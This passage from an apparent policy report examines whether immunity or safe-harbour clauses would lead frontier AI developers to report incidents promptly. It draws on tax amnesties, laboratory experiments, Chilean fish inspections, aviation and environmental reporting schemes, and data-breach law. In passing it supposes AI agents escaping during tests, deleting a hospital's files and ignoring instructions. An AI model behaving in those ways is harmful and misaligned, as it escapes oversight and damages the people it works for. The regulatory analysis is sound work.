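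When taxpayers in the model declare less, the government needs money more urgently and is more likely to announce an amnesty, so expecting an amnesty makes one more likely. The same economy can end up with honest taxpayers and rare amnesties, or with widespread evasion and almost certain amnesties. An AI regulator doesn't depend on fines for income, but a shortage of reports could have the same effect as a shortage of revenue. If developers hold back information in the hope of better terms, legislators may offer those terms to get it.

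A permanent offer of leniency can have better effects. In the model in *Voluntary Disclosure Programs for Tax Evaders* (Schmittdiel, 2015), some people feel guiltier after cheating than they expected and want to put things right. The offer lets them do so, which can raise government revenue even if everyone knows about the offer in advance. The offer may also tempt more people to cheat, since they can change their minds later. Germany has long had such an offer for tax evaders, and since 2015 it has charged those with larger debts an additional 10% to 20%.

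Companies don't feel guilt, but their leaders change, and a new chief executive or head of safety may find an old violation and want to distance themselves from it. A permanent clause would let them report it immediately, whereas if they had just missed an amnesty, they would have to wait for the next one. The argument depends on how often this happens at a handful of companies, which Schmittdiel's model does not cover.

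A proposal for immunity can lead a firm to delay its report before any law passes. Under even enforcement, the firm reports at once because waiting adds $167,000 of risk a month and brings in only $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance each month that legislators will cut the cost of reporting from $2 million to $1 million, waiting is worth another $100,000 a month. The total benefit of $200,000 then exceeds the added risk, so the firm waits.

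Legislators could exclude violations that a company discovered before the law took effect, but that again relies on a date the company controls. Extending the new protection to companies that had already reported would be more effective. A company would then save nothing in fines by waiting for the law, although no law can undo the publicity from an earlier report. Moran's bill protects only reports submitted under it, so a developer that expected it to pass would have a reason to delay reporting until it did.

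## Laboratory and field experiments

The models predict that a firm will report once reporting leaves it no worse off than staying silent, and that it will adapt to inspections it can foresee. Researchers have tested the first prediction on students in laboratories and the second on fish sellers in Chile.

### Smaller fines for those who disclose

Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, ran a game with 180 students at the University of Massachusetts. Each student chose an accident risk between 5% and 95%. A higher risk brought higher earnings, and an accident cost nothing unless an audit uncovered it. The chance of an audit was 60% and the fine was $2.50, so an unreported accident cost $1.50 on average.

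All the students first played without any way to disclose. They then played versions in which they could disclose an accident to avoid the audit and pay a smaller fine.

| Fine for a disclosed accident | Students who chose to disclose | Expected accidents | Accidents the authority learns of | Accidents that stay hidden | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure not possible | – | 92 | 55 | 37 | 108 |
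| $2.35 | 38 | 83 | 58 | 25 | 96 |
| $1.50 | 79 | 91 | 72 | 19 | 82 |
| $0.97 | 117 | 112 | 98 | 13 | 61 |

The numbers of accidents and audits are averages that follow from the students' choices, not counts of what happened in the game.

The $1.50 fine tests Kaplow and Shavell's recommendation to charge those who confess what they would expect to pay if they kept quiet. As their model predicts, accidents stayed at the same level while the authority learned of more of them with fewer audits. But only 44% of the students chose to disclose. At 97 cents, 35% kept quiet, although silence cost them 53 cents more per accident on average. At $2.35, 21% disclosed even though silence was cheaper. In the model, everyone switches to reporting at the same fine, whereas the share of students who disclosed rose gradually as the fine fell. Some students may have liked the gamble of keeping quiet and others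 disliked it, but Murphy and Stranlund did not measure attitudes to risk.

The largest discount in the table also made the students less careful. Their average risk of an accident rose from 51% to 62%, which led to 20 more accidents than in the game without disclosure. But fewer accidents stayed hidden, because the authority learned of nearly all of them. The 97-cent fine reduces total harm compared with the $1.50 fine only if a known accident does about four-fifths less damage than a hidden one. This could happen, for example, if early clean-up prevents the rest of the damage, as in Innes's model.

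In three more versions of the game, the students had to pay 20 cents to find out whether they had caused an accident, and could disclose only if they had paid. With a 97-cent fine, the number who disclosed fell from 117 to 94. This supports Pfaff and Sanchirico's concern that firms may prefer not to look. The 20 cents was 8% of the full fine. For a developer facing California's maximum fine of $1 million, the same share would be $80,000. A thorough search of old logs could easily cost that much in engineers' time.

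None of the versions offered full immunity. The smallest fine was 60 cents, in a version where students also had to pay to find out. In that version, 134 students disclosed and the expected number of accidents rose to 119. Full immunity would have left students who planned to disclose with no reason to take care. A developer usually has other reasons, such as keeping its customers, so immunity would probably make it less careless than the game implies. The game is more realistic for precautions that only protect outsiders.

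Other features of the game make it hard to apply the numbers to a large company. The students knew the chance of an audit, and it was high. If it had been 5%, the authority would have had to reduce the $2.50 fine to about 12 cents to make disclosure as cheap, on average, as staying silent. Students who disclosed also faced no further costs, such as a lawsuit.

The students also had to commit to disclosing or not before they knew if an accident had happened. This is more like a company adopting a policy of reporting incidents than like executives later deciding whether to follow it in an embarrassing case. Because the students couldn't disclose later, the game provides no evidence on timing either.

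### Two people who can inform on each other

Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Ordered Leniency*, tested their model of the race to report. They put 288 students from Boston-area universities into anonymous pairs. If both players agreed, the pair could commit an unnamed "act" that earned each of them between 200 and 1,600 tokens, worth about $7 to $55. Each player then had 90 seconds to decide whether to report it.

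The fine was 900 tokens. The chance of detection was 40% if both players kept quiet, but if one reported, the other's chance rose to 90%. A third of the pairs played without leniency, a third with a small discount for the first player to report, and a third with a large discount. The second player to report paid the full fine.

With the strong discount, reporting was cheaper than staying silent whatever the partner did. With the mild discount, it was cheaper only if the partner reported too, so under the model, players race to report only if they distrust each other.

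| | No leniency | Mild discount | Strong discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for the first to report (tokens) | 900 | 420 | 300 |
| Players who reported after committing the act | 6% | 76% | 90% |
| Players whom the authority detected | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Average fine per player who committed the act (tokens) | 476 | 638 | 588 |
| Pairs that did not commit the act, out of 48 | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| The model's prediction for those pairs, if players distrust each other | 4 | 26 | 15 |

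Leniency had a very large effect on reporting. Even with the mild discount, both partners kept quiet in only 5% of the pairs that committed the act. Players who reported under either discount took two to three seconds on average, so they were clearly trying to report first. The mild discount led to slightly fewer reports than the strong one but almost the same detection rate, because a single report usually exposed both players. The mild discount also led to higher fines, as the model predicts for players who distrust each other.

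With leniency, slightly fewer pairs refrained from harmful acts. The model predicts that more would, because leniency raised the fine they could expect to pay. The three groups differed by five pairs at most, which could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that leniency encourages harmful acts. Near-certain detection prevented far fewer harmful acts than the model predicts.

Landeo and Spier suspect that many players overestimated their chance of reporting first. With the strong discount, a player sure of winning the race expected to pay 300 tokens, compared with an expected 360 without leniency, so the act looked cheaper. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not measure players' beliefs about the race. Executives could make the same mistake if they assumed that their company would always report an incident before a victim or an employee did.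 They might then see a safe-harbour clause as a guaranteed discount and take more risks.

The result on reporting, like the model, applies to frontier developers mainly when two parties share a violation. Even then, the students were strangers who met once through a computer, unlike a developer and its regular contractor. A company also can't decide in three seconds, because its engineers and lawyers first have to establish what happened. The players could choose when to report within the 90 seconds, but they had nothing to gain by waiting, so the experiment can't show what a developer would do if a product launch or an inspection campaign gave it a reason to delay.

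Cartels come closer to lasting business relationships, because their members deal with each other repeatedly. Landeo and Spier cite a laboratory study by Maria Bigoni and colleagues, *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), in which leniency led to fewer cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. A possible reason, from a theory Giancarlo Spagnolo published in 2005, is that members can use leniency to punish anyone who breaks the cartel's agreement by reporting them. A developer and a contractor that had hidden an incident together could threaten each other in the same way, so leniency might help keep both quiet.

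### Inspections that fish sellers could predict

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. In 2015 its fisheries authority, Sernapesca, let researchers randomize which street markets its inspectors visited during the ban and how they scheduled the visits. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports the results. Unlike the students, the sellers ran real businesses and faced real penalties. Inspectors who found illegal hake confiscated it and imposed a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings for a typical seller. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, two weeks' revenue would be about $385 million, somewhat more than the EU's maximum fine for a developer of that size.

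Fish sellers in Chile move between several neighbourhood markets during the week, in groups called circuits. The experiment covered 106 circuits, and inspectors visited 83 of them. They followed a predictable schedule in 39, for example the same weekdays at 9 a.m., and the researchers varied the days in the other 44. Separately, 34 circuits received two or more visits a week and 49 received one. To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent 29 trained shoppers posing as ordinary customers to ask for hake.

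The results measure the chance that a stall offered hake, not the quantity it sold. This chance fell by 36 percentage points during September even in circuits without inspections, and the table shows how much further it fell in inspected circuits. The figures for openly displayed hake come from an earlier version of the study, *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018).

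| Inspection schedule | Extra fall in fresh hake on open display | Extra fall in hake of any kind, including hidden or "frozen" |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 9.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Unpredictable | 24.3 points | 19.2 points |

Neither of the falls under the predictable schedule is statistically distinguishable from zero. The measure that includes hidden and "frozen" fish is better for judging enforcement, because hidden fish have still been caught. On that measure, the gap between the two schedules is 13.2 points, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because the data for unpredictable inspections are consistent with anything from about 1 to 38 points.

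Unpredictable inspections cost 10% more than predictable ones, because inspectors had to be available at more times. But Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak estimate that they cost $4.51 for each hake saved, compared with $13.11 for predictable inspections. An information campaign that asked consumers not to buy hake cost $4.98 per hake saved. The government later chose to expand that campaign instead of the inspections, partly because sellers would probably have found new ways around them.

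### How the sellers adapted

Sellers who faced inspections used two main tricks. Some hid their hake, often in a cooler behind the price board, and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal in September, but inspectors were more lenient about it. Many sellers told the undercover shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh.

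In circuits with inspections, the shoppers found "frozen" hake at 7.2% of stalls and hidden hake at 3.2%, but they found neither at markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected circuit. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding or "freezing" it. Hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under the other schedules.

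Sellers also moved their illegal sales. The same seller was more likely to offer hake at markets and on weekdays without inspections, and some sellers closed their stalls at the markets that inspectors visited. This evidence is weaker because Sernapesca chose which markets to visit within each circuit, partly for convenience, so the markets it skipped may have differed in other ways.

More frequent inspections seemed to work less well. Hake of any kind fell by an extra 16.2 points with one visit a week and by 7.0 points with more frequent visits. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that sellers who were inspected more often learned faster what inspectors overlooked. But a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, and the researchers' simulations suggest that frequent visits eventually work better once everyone has learned the loopholes. It would be a mistake to inspect AI developers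 less often because of this result.

### From fish stalls to AI developers

The hake experiment tests evasion. The sellers had no way to report themselves and no promise of leniency, so it can't show whether or when immunity would have brought anyone forward. It does support the timing models' assumption that regulated people learn an authority's schedule and plan around it. Small traders did so within a month, without lawyers or a compliance department. A frontier developer has far more resources to study an authority's habits and would probably learn at least as quickly.

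The experiment applies best to violations that a developer repeats and can interrupt on inspection days, such as failing to isolate its tests adequately. A developer cannot change when a past incident happened, only when it reports it. The incident leaves logs that an inspector can find months later unless the developer has deleted them.

The "frozen" fish, the sellers' more common trick, is a closer parallel because it relied on a date that inspectors couldn't easily check. Developers face a similar temptation to misstate when they discovered an incident, and they might also relabel the incident itself. Moran's bill, for example, excludes some behaviour that testers provoked deliberately, so a developer could describe an unexpected escape as a planned test. The inspectors in Chile made the "frozen" claim more attractive by going easy on sellers who made it. An AI authority could avoid that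 mistake by asking for the original test plan before it accepts that an incident was a test.

None of these experiments varied both immunity and the predictability of inspections, and none used staff from AI developers. A new experiment could give engineers, lawyers and executives from these companies a violation that earns money in every round. Researchers would offer immunity to a random half of the participants, then announce the date of an inspection campaign to a random half of those with immunity and a random half of those without. By recording whether and in which round each person reports, they could distinguish additional reports due to immunity from reports that people delay until just before the campaign.

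## Reporting records under immunity in aviation, environmental and data regulation

Aviation, environmental and data protection regulators have long offered protection to people and companies that report themselves. Aviation has the longest record, but its programmes mainly protect individual pilots, controllers and mechanics, whereas a safe-harbour clause for AI would protect companies. Studies of environmental self-reporting cover companies, whose choice is closer to the one a frontier developer faces.

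### Near-collisions from 1956 to 1971

In 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the safety rules for US aviation, wanted to learn more about near-collisions between aircraft. It promised not to discipline pilots who reported one, and it kept their names confidential. According to the official chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), the Board could still act on information it obtained by other means, so this was a use restriction. The Board ended the programme after three years because, according to a notice from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the reports had become so predictable that more of them would only repeat what it already knew.

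The FAA made a much more generous offer in 1968. Its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) explains that the agency had heard many people did not report near-collisions because they feared enforcement. If anyone reported one, the FAA would take no action against anyone involved, even if its own investigation later proved a violation. This penalty immunity had no exception for deliberate violations. The policy asked people to report by radio as soon as possible but set no deadline for keeping the protection.

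At the end of that year, the FAA called reporting under the policy "successful" and extended the policy in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968). It extended the policy again, to 31 December 1971, in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969). According to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the agency then let the immunity lapse because the later data had only confirmed its first findings.

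Authorities rarely grant immunity and then withdraw it, so the FAA's programme could have been a good test of whether immunity persuades people to report. If it does, reports should have risen when immunity began in 1968 and dropped when it ended in 1972. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that reports "fell dramatically" after the immunity ended, and that the FAA abandoned the programme because so few came in. But he gives no yearly counts, and his evidence is testimony to Congress in 1979, when aviation groups were fighting to keep a later immunity. He also says the immunity ended after about a year, although FAA documents show that it lasted four.

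The drop probably happened, since the FAA itself believed that fear kept people from reporting. But pilots may also have lost interest once the agency finished its study and stopped asking for reports.

### Reports to an agency that cannot punish

In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines flight crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. United Airlines had warned its pilots after an earlier close call but had no way to share the warning with other airlines, according to General Aviation News (2012). The FAA responded in 1975 with a reporting programme for all kinds of hazards. The agency would not discipline people over an incident reported within five days, unless it involved an accident, a crime or serious misconduct. But the reports went to the FAA itself, which could take away a pilot's licence. Linda Connell, who later ran the successor programme, told General Aviation News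 that nobody submitted a report.

According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the Air Line Pilots Association insisted that someone other than the FAA receive the reports. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over in April 1976 and opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The table compares the four designs the FAA has tried.

| | 1968–71 | 1975–76 | 1976–79 | Since 1979 |
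|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Near-collisions | Any hazard | Any hazard | Any hazard |
| Who receives the report | FAA | FAA | NASA | NASA |
| Who escapes punishment | Everyone involved | Everyone involved | Everyone involved | Only the person who reports |
| Deadline | None | 5 days | 5 days, with up to 15 for the full report | 10 days |
| Main exclusions | None | Accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | The same | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, incompetence, recent violations |
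| Reports | Said to have fallen sharply when immunity ended | None, or very few | More than 5,000 a year | About 32,000 a year by 1997 |

NASA received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Eisenbraun says reports increased about tenfold over the FAA's programme, which would imply roughly 150 a quarter under the FAA. Connell says the FAA received none, so one of the two must be wrong, but they agree that it received very few.

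The FAA offered to waive punishment both before and after the change, so the waiver alone can't explain the increase. Greater trust in NASA is the obvious explanation, but pilots' and controllers' organisations had also agreed to recommend the new system after the FAA accepted changes such as deleting airlines' names from the database. An AI authority that both receives reports and sets fines might therefore get few reports even with a generous immunity clause, though the aviation record can't show how much a separate recipient would help.

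### What a pilot gets today

The current rule, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), bars the agency from using a report sent to NASA, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action. For example, a pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake can describe the event on a form and send it to NASA. NASA stamps the strip of the form that bears the pilot's name, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then removes anything else that could identify the people involved.

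The FAA may still learn about the flight from a controller or a radar record, and it can then investigate and formally find that the pilot broke the rules. But it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot shows the receipt, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The pilot therefore gets both a use restriction and conditional penalty immunity.

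The 10-day filing deadline runs from when the pilot knew, or should have known, about the violation. Before the FAA changed the wording in 2011, it ran from the violation itself. AOPA explains that under the old wording, a pilot who first heard of a mistake when an inspector phoned weeks later had missed the deadline, though many officials still granted the waiver. The current clause has no final cut-off, so a pilot who didn't know about the violation until such a call can still file afterward.

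This design also gives pilots little reason to wait for a convenient moment to report. Reporting does them almost no harm and the report stays secret, while waiting risks missing the deadline. Under the waiting rule, a pilot who faces even a small chance of detection then does best to report at once.

### How much immunity was needed

Until the FAA narrowed immunity in 1979, one report protected everyone involved in an incident. The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, told Congress that this had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. By that count, immunity blocked about a quarter of the FAA's cases. Congressman John Burton replied that in more than a quarter of the blocked cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. In another 40%, he found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures.

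Bond wanted to abolish the waiver and keep only the confidentiality. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association warned that nobody would give details and then let the FAA "build a case against him". The union president had misunderstood the proposal, because the FAA still would not have seen the reports. But legal protection works only if the people it covers understand and trust it. After protests, Bond settled for the narrower waiver in the last column of the table.

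Reporting continued to grow. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* gives an increase from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year, although Eisenbraun's figure for the early years is higher. William Reynard, who directed the system at NASA, argued in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the broader waiver would eventually have destroyed the programme, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. He thought a reporting system might succeed without waiving penalties, but that a bar on using the reports was essential.

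The growth in reports after 1979 supports Reynard's view that reporters didn't need blanket immunity, but it doesn't show that a use restriction alone would have been enough, because a waiver remained. The new rule may also have inflated the number of reports, because each pilot now needed a personal receipt, which gave two pilots in the same cockpit a reason to file separate reports about one event.

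### From pilots to companies

Even with immunity, reporting is much more burdensome for a company than for a pilot. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but an authority would struggle to conceal which of a handful of frontier developers had an incident, especially if the model behaved distinctively. A developer's lawyers would also probably want to review every sentence of a report, while a pilot can fill in the form in an evening.

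The aviation immunity excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. An equivalent clause for AI would protect a developer whose agent nearly deleted a hospital's files, but perhaps not one whose agent deleted them. That might be reasonable if the authority would hear about the deletion anyway.

NASA's system is therefore a better model for protecting engineers who report incidents at their own company than for protecting the company itself. The FAA has a separate programme for airlines that disclose their own violations, which has had its own problems.

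EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, also protects mainly individuals. A pilot, controller or mechanic must report a listed event within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, usually to their employer, which then has 72 hours to inform the authority. Member states may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only from the report. If states bring a disciplinary or administrative case on other evidence, they may not use the report against the reporter or the people it names. Employers may not penalise these people either. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

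The regulation also changed which events people had to report, so comparing the number of reports before and after 2015 would reveal little about the effect of this protection. An earlier Danish reform allows a better comparison. In 2001 Denmark promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they reported, and made failing to report an offence. According to Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, Denmark's air traffic service, controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other rose from about 15 to at least 40, so most of the extra reports concerned other kinds of events. The new penalty for not reporting may also explain some of the increase.

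### Environmental immunity for companies

EPA adopted its Audit Policy in the mid-1990s and in 2000 extended the deadline for reporting violations from 10 to 21 days. Besides meeting the conditions on discovery and disclosure described earlier, a company normally has to correct the violation within 60 days, take steps to prevent another and cooperate with the agency.

The policy excludes a company that committed the same or a closely related violation at the same facility in the previous three years. It also excludes violations that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger. If legislators copied this exclusion into an AI law, developers would have no protection for the incidents that authorities most need to hear about quickly. Without the exclusion, a company could escape punishment for a disaster it caused by cutting corners.

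Many US states passed laws in the 1990s that went further. Some gave immunity for disclosed violations, some created an audit privilege, which keeps a company's internal audit documents out of evidence, and some did both. In Texas, a company must notify the state before it starts an audit and normally has six months to finish. If the company promptly discloses and corrects a violation found in the audit, the state waives civil and administrative penalties, with exceptions such as intentional violations. EPA can still enforce federal law against the company, so the company may not regard the state's immunity as complete.

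The Texas notice gives the authority a date the company cannot later change. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a developer to claim that it found a March incident in December if the audit it relied on ended in June. But a developer that already knew about an incident could start an audit just to "discover" it.

### Which companies disclose

Because the state laws differed, researchers could compare companies with and without immunity. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions: Self-Policing in the Shadow of the Regulator* (2008) analysed which regulated facilities disclosed violations under EPA's Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement, such as an inspection, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

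Both results match the reporting condition from the economic models. The study is also the best evidence here that immunity affects companies as well as individuals. Immunity made a difference even though companies still faced clean-up costs and bad publicity.

Other explanations are possible, however. Regulators tend to inspect facilities they suspect, and those facilities may have more violations to disclose. States that passed immunity laws may also have differed in other ways, such as having friendlier relations with industry. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but seldom remove them. The study also covers only enforcement that had already happened, so it can't show whether companies held back disclosures until just before an inspection they expected.

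The results for AI could also be smaller. EPA and the states oversee thousands of facilities with familiar duties, such as filing reports on the chemicals they store, and plant managers usually know what inspectors will look for. Frontier developers have had few inspections. An AI authority that offers immunity before it has shown that it can find violations may therefore get less from the offer than EPA did.

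### What companies disclose, and what they gain

Pfaff and Sanchirico had warned that firms may disclose only their minor violations. They examined this in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) by comparing violations disclosed under EPA's Audit Policy with those the agency had found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and failures to file required paperwork were especially common. Some companies may have had no worse violations to report, but the study is still a reason not to judge a safe-harbour clause by how many companies use it.

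Disclosure can bring benefits beyond a lower fine. In *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), Sarah Stafford used US records on hazardous waste and found that facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected later. The reduction was larger for facilities with poor compliance records. Frequently inspected facilities were also more likely to disclose. Stafford concluded that facilities might be able to use disclosures strategically to reduce future enforcement.

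A developer could do the same. Suppose it is hiding a violation that would cost it $10 million if inspectors found it, and they have a 10% chance of finding it. If the developer reports a late safety document and the authority responds by halving its inspections, the chance falls to 5% and the developer saves $500,000 on average. It would still come out ahead if the report cost it $100,000.

Whether regulators should reward disclosure with fewer inspections depends on what companies do afterwards. Short and Toffel's follow-up, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, also found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that disclosed. These companies then improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that the reduced enforcement was justified on average. Fewer inspections could explain part of the improvement in compliance, because they find fewer violations,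 but they explain the improvement in environmental performance less well.

These results are compatible with Stafford's, because most companies that disclose may be improving while a few use disclosure to keep inspectors away. An authority that oversees thousands of facilities may accept a few such cases. But with five or six frontier developers, one that exploited the system could matter more than all the others. An AI authority could therefore waive fines for self-reports without letting the reports affect its inspections.

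### Data breaches and cyberattacks

Companies in the EU must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under section 43(4) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, the authority may use the notification against the company in proceedings to impose a fine only if the company consents. The same applies to the notice that the company sends to the people affected, and a similar clause restricts use in criminal cases. The authority can still order the company to fix its systems, and victims can still claim compensation.

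Moran's bill lacks this protection for notices to victims. With a German-style clause, the developer could warn the freight company without giving the authority a document it could use to set a fine.

The restriction would not prevent a fine based on other evidence. In 2018 the German chat platform Knuddels reported that hackers had stolen the data of about 330,000 users. The hackers had already published the data. Knuddels also told the authority that it had stored passwords unencrypted. The authority praised its openness and fined it €20,000, a small fraction of the legal maximum. Lawyers also dispute whether a national law may limit the fines that an EU regulation provides for, so companies cannot be certain that the restriction would hold.

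No published study appears to have measured whether section 43(4) leads companies to report more breaches, and simple counts don't suggest a large effect. The law firm DLA Piper counted 37,636 notifications in Germany and 40,647 in the Netherlands from May 2018 to January 2020. The Dutch figure was about five times as high per person. However, Dutch companies had been required to report breaches since 2016 and may have been more used to reporting small ones. A useful study would need to compare similar German companies with and without the protection, but the clause covers all of them.

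The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), the US cyber statute discussed earlier, will require companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Its protections for reports are broad but favour companies that come forward. If a company stays silent, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can ask it for information and then issue a subpoena. The agency may pass what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors and regulators. The subpoena therefore works like a cut-off for these protections, set separately for each company.

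CIRCIA's reporting duty takes effect only through a final rule. The agency proposed one in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. CIRCIA's protections can serve as a drafting model, but even on that timetable, companies would have had at most a few months of mandatory reporting by the end of 2026, which is too little to judge whether they respond to the protections.

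### What a rise in reports can mean

Reports may increase after an authority introduces immunity because people have become more candid, because more incidents have occurred, or because people now report trivial events as a precaution. Bond complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Some of those reports may have been useful, but their number was a better measure of the airline's caution than of safety.

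The number of recorded incidents can rise because an agency changes how it counts reports, even if no one files a new one. After the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike, the FAA cited a fall in near-collision reports as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group then obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many were missing from the agency's database. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how the FAA began to log every report on arrival and corrected its earlier figures from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984.

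An authority has to adjust for the amount of activity to tell whether a rise in reports reflects greater candour or more incidents. Moore notes that near-collision reports seemed to increase with air traffic, so reports per flight would be more informative than the total. For AI, the equivalent might be reports per million hours of agent use, though even that rate would mislead if developers gave their agents riskier tasks from one year to the next.

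Grading reports by severity can help deal with trivial ones. The FAA accepted any event that a crew member believed was a near-collision, whatever the distance. It then classified events with less than 100 feet between the aircraft as "critical". Critical events involving commercial aircraft rose from 36 in 1985 to 48 in 1986, and accident investigators took this more seriously than the overall increase. But the grades apply only to reported incidents, as the GAO's *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989) points out, so a rise in critical reports may also reflect more willingness to report.

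It can also be hard to tell from a single report whether an incident is trivial. Reynard wrote that his staff could not define a trivial report, because several minor ones together might reveal a serious problem. In an example Eisenbraun gives from Las Vegas, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet at night, although the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. The pilot landed safely, and the report might have looked like one person's confusion, but NASA had already received a similar one. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. An AI authority might likewise learn far more from three developers reporting that an agent ignored an instruction than from one such report.

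Actual accidents are an imperfect check on reports because the two can point to different problems. In the FAA's 1968 study, most hazardous near-collisions happened in busy airspace near large airports, but accident investigators found that most of that year's 38 actual collisions happened in uncongested airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. Pilots there may have been less likely to notice or report a near miss. Collisions and near-collision reports can also move in opposite directions. In 1985 the FAA recorded 777 near-collisions, more than in 1984, while the number of actual collisions was the second lowest in 20 years.

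The environmental studies avoid some of these problems. Short and Toffel compared facilities under different conditions, so a nationwide change in the number of violations would not by itself explain their result. Pfaff and Sanchirico looked at the seriousness of what companies disclosed, and *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* looked at how companies behaved after disclosing. NASA deletes its reporters' names. This confidentiality encourages people to report, but it prevents researchers from tracking their later behavior and makes it harder to find out why they reported.

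None of these methods measures how many incidents go unreported. For AI, an authority could estimate this by inspecting a random sample of developers' logs each year and checking which incidents in it had already been reported. Suppose developers had reported 10 of the 50 incidents in the first sample, and total reports double after a safe-harbour clause takes effect. If they had reported 20 of 50 in an equally large second sample, they have become more candid. If they had reported 20 of 100, incidents have doubled and developers still report one in five.

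## Timing records from tax, antitrust, corporate crime and inspections

To tell whether a company held back a report, researchers need to know when the company discovered its violation, when it reported, and when it learned that enforcement was coming. A count of reports doesn't include these dates, and few records contain all three. Tax offices and prosecutors know when a report arrived and sometimes what prompted it, so their records are direct evidence on the timing of self-reports. Other studies contain no self-reports but provide indirect evidence by showing whether people change their conduct around inspection times they can predict.

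| Record | Who had to decide | Evidence on the timing of self-reports | Did they know the important date in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German tax evaders, 2010 | Individuals | Direct | No |
| German tax evaders, 2014 | Individuals | Direct | Yes |
| US offshore accounts, 2009 | Individuals | Direct | Yes, the closing date |
| Cartel leniency | Companies | Direct | Seldom |
| US Justice Department cases | Companies | Direct | Seldom |
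| US securities windows | Companies | Direct | Yes, the closing date |
| Southwest Airlines, 2007 | One company | Direct, but a single case | No |
| US air monitoring | Cities and polluters | Indirect | Yes |
| Chinese inspection campaigns | Power plants | Indirect | In part |
| Oil discharges in the North Sea | Ships | Indirect | Yes |

### How to recognise a delayed report

The most visible sign of strategic timing is bunching, a cluster of reports shortly before enforcement tightens or protection ends. But an enforcement campaign also makes companies search harder for violations and so find more. A developer that hears in May about inspections in July may search its old logs in June, discover an incident from January and report it the next day. Its report would add to the cluster even though the developer had not withheld anything.

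The dates in each case can help to separate the explanations.

| What the company did | Time from incident to discovery | Time from discovery to report | Reports after the campaign begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back a known incident | As usual | Long | Fewer than usual |
| Searched harder | Long | Short | May stay high while searches continue |
| Finished its reviews faster | As usual | Shorter than usual | A brief dip |

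These timing records depend on the date of discovery, which a company can misstate. Even accurate dates won't show that a company deliberately avoided looking for problems until the campaign approached, because it would still report soon after discovery.

A comparison group also helps show how much of a rise in disclosures the campaign caused. If developers outside the authority's reach disclose more incidents in the same weeks too, something else, such as a widely reported accident, probably caused part of the rise.

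### German tax evaders

Germany has long let tax evaders escape punishment if they report themselves before an investigation starts and pay what they owe with interest. On 26 February 2010 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid an informant €2.5 million for data on German-owned accounts in Switzerland. *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2015) reports that Germans filed 28,329 self-reports that year, about 18,100 more than the average for 2006 to 2009.

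The offer had not changed, so better terms can't explain the increase. People came forward because the detection rate had risen. Schmittdiel explains permanent disclosure offers by changes in how guilty people feel, but those feelings are unlikely to have changed for so many people in the same year, and he accepts that perceived risk is often the reason. The 2010 figures show that reports follow news about enforcement, as Short and Toffel found for polluting facilities after inspections. They don't show that anyone planned a report around a future date, because evaders couldn't foresee the purchase.

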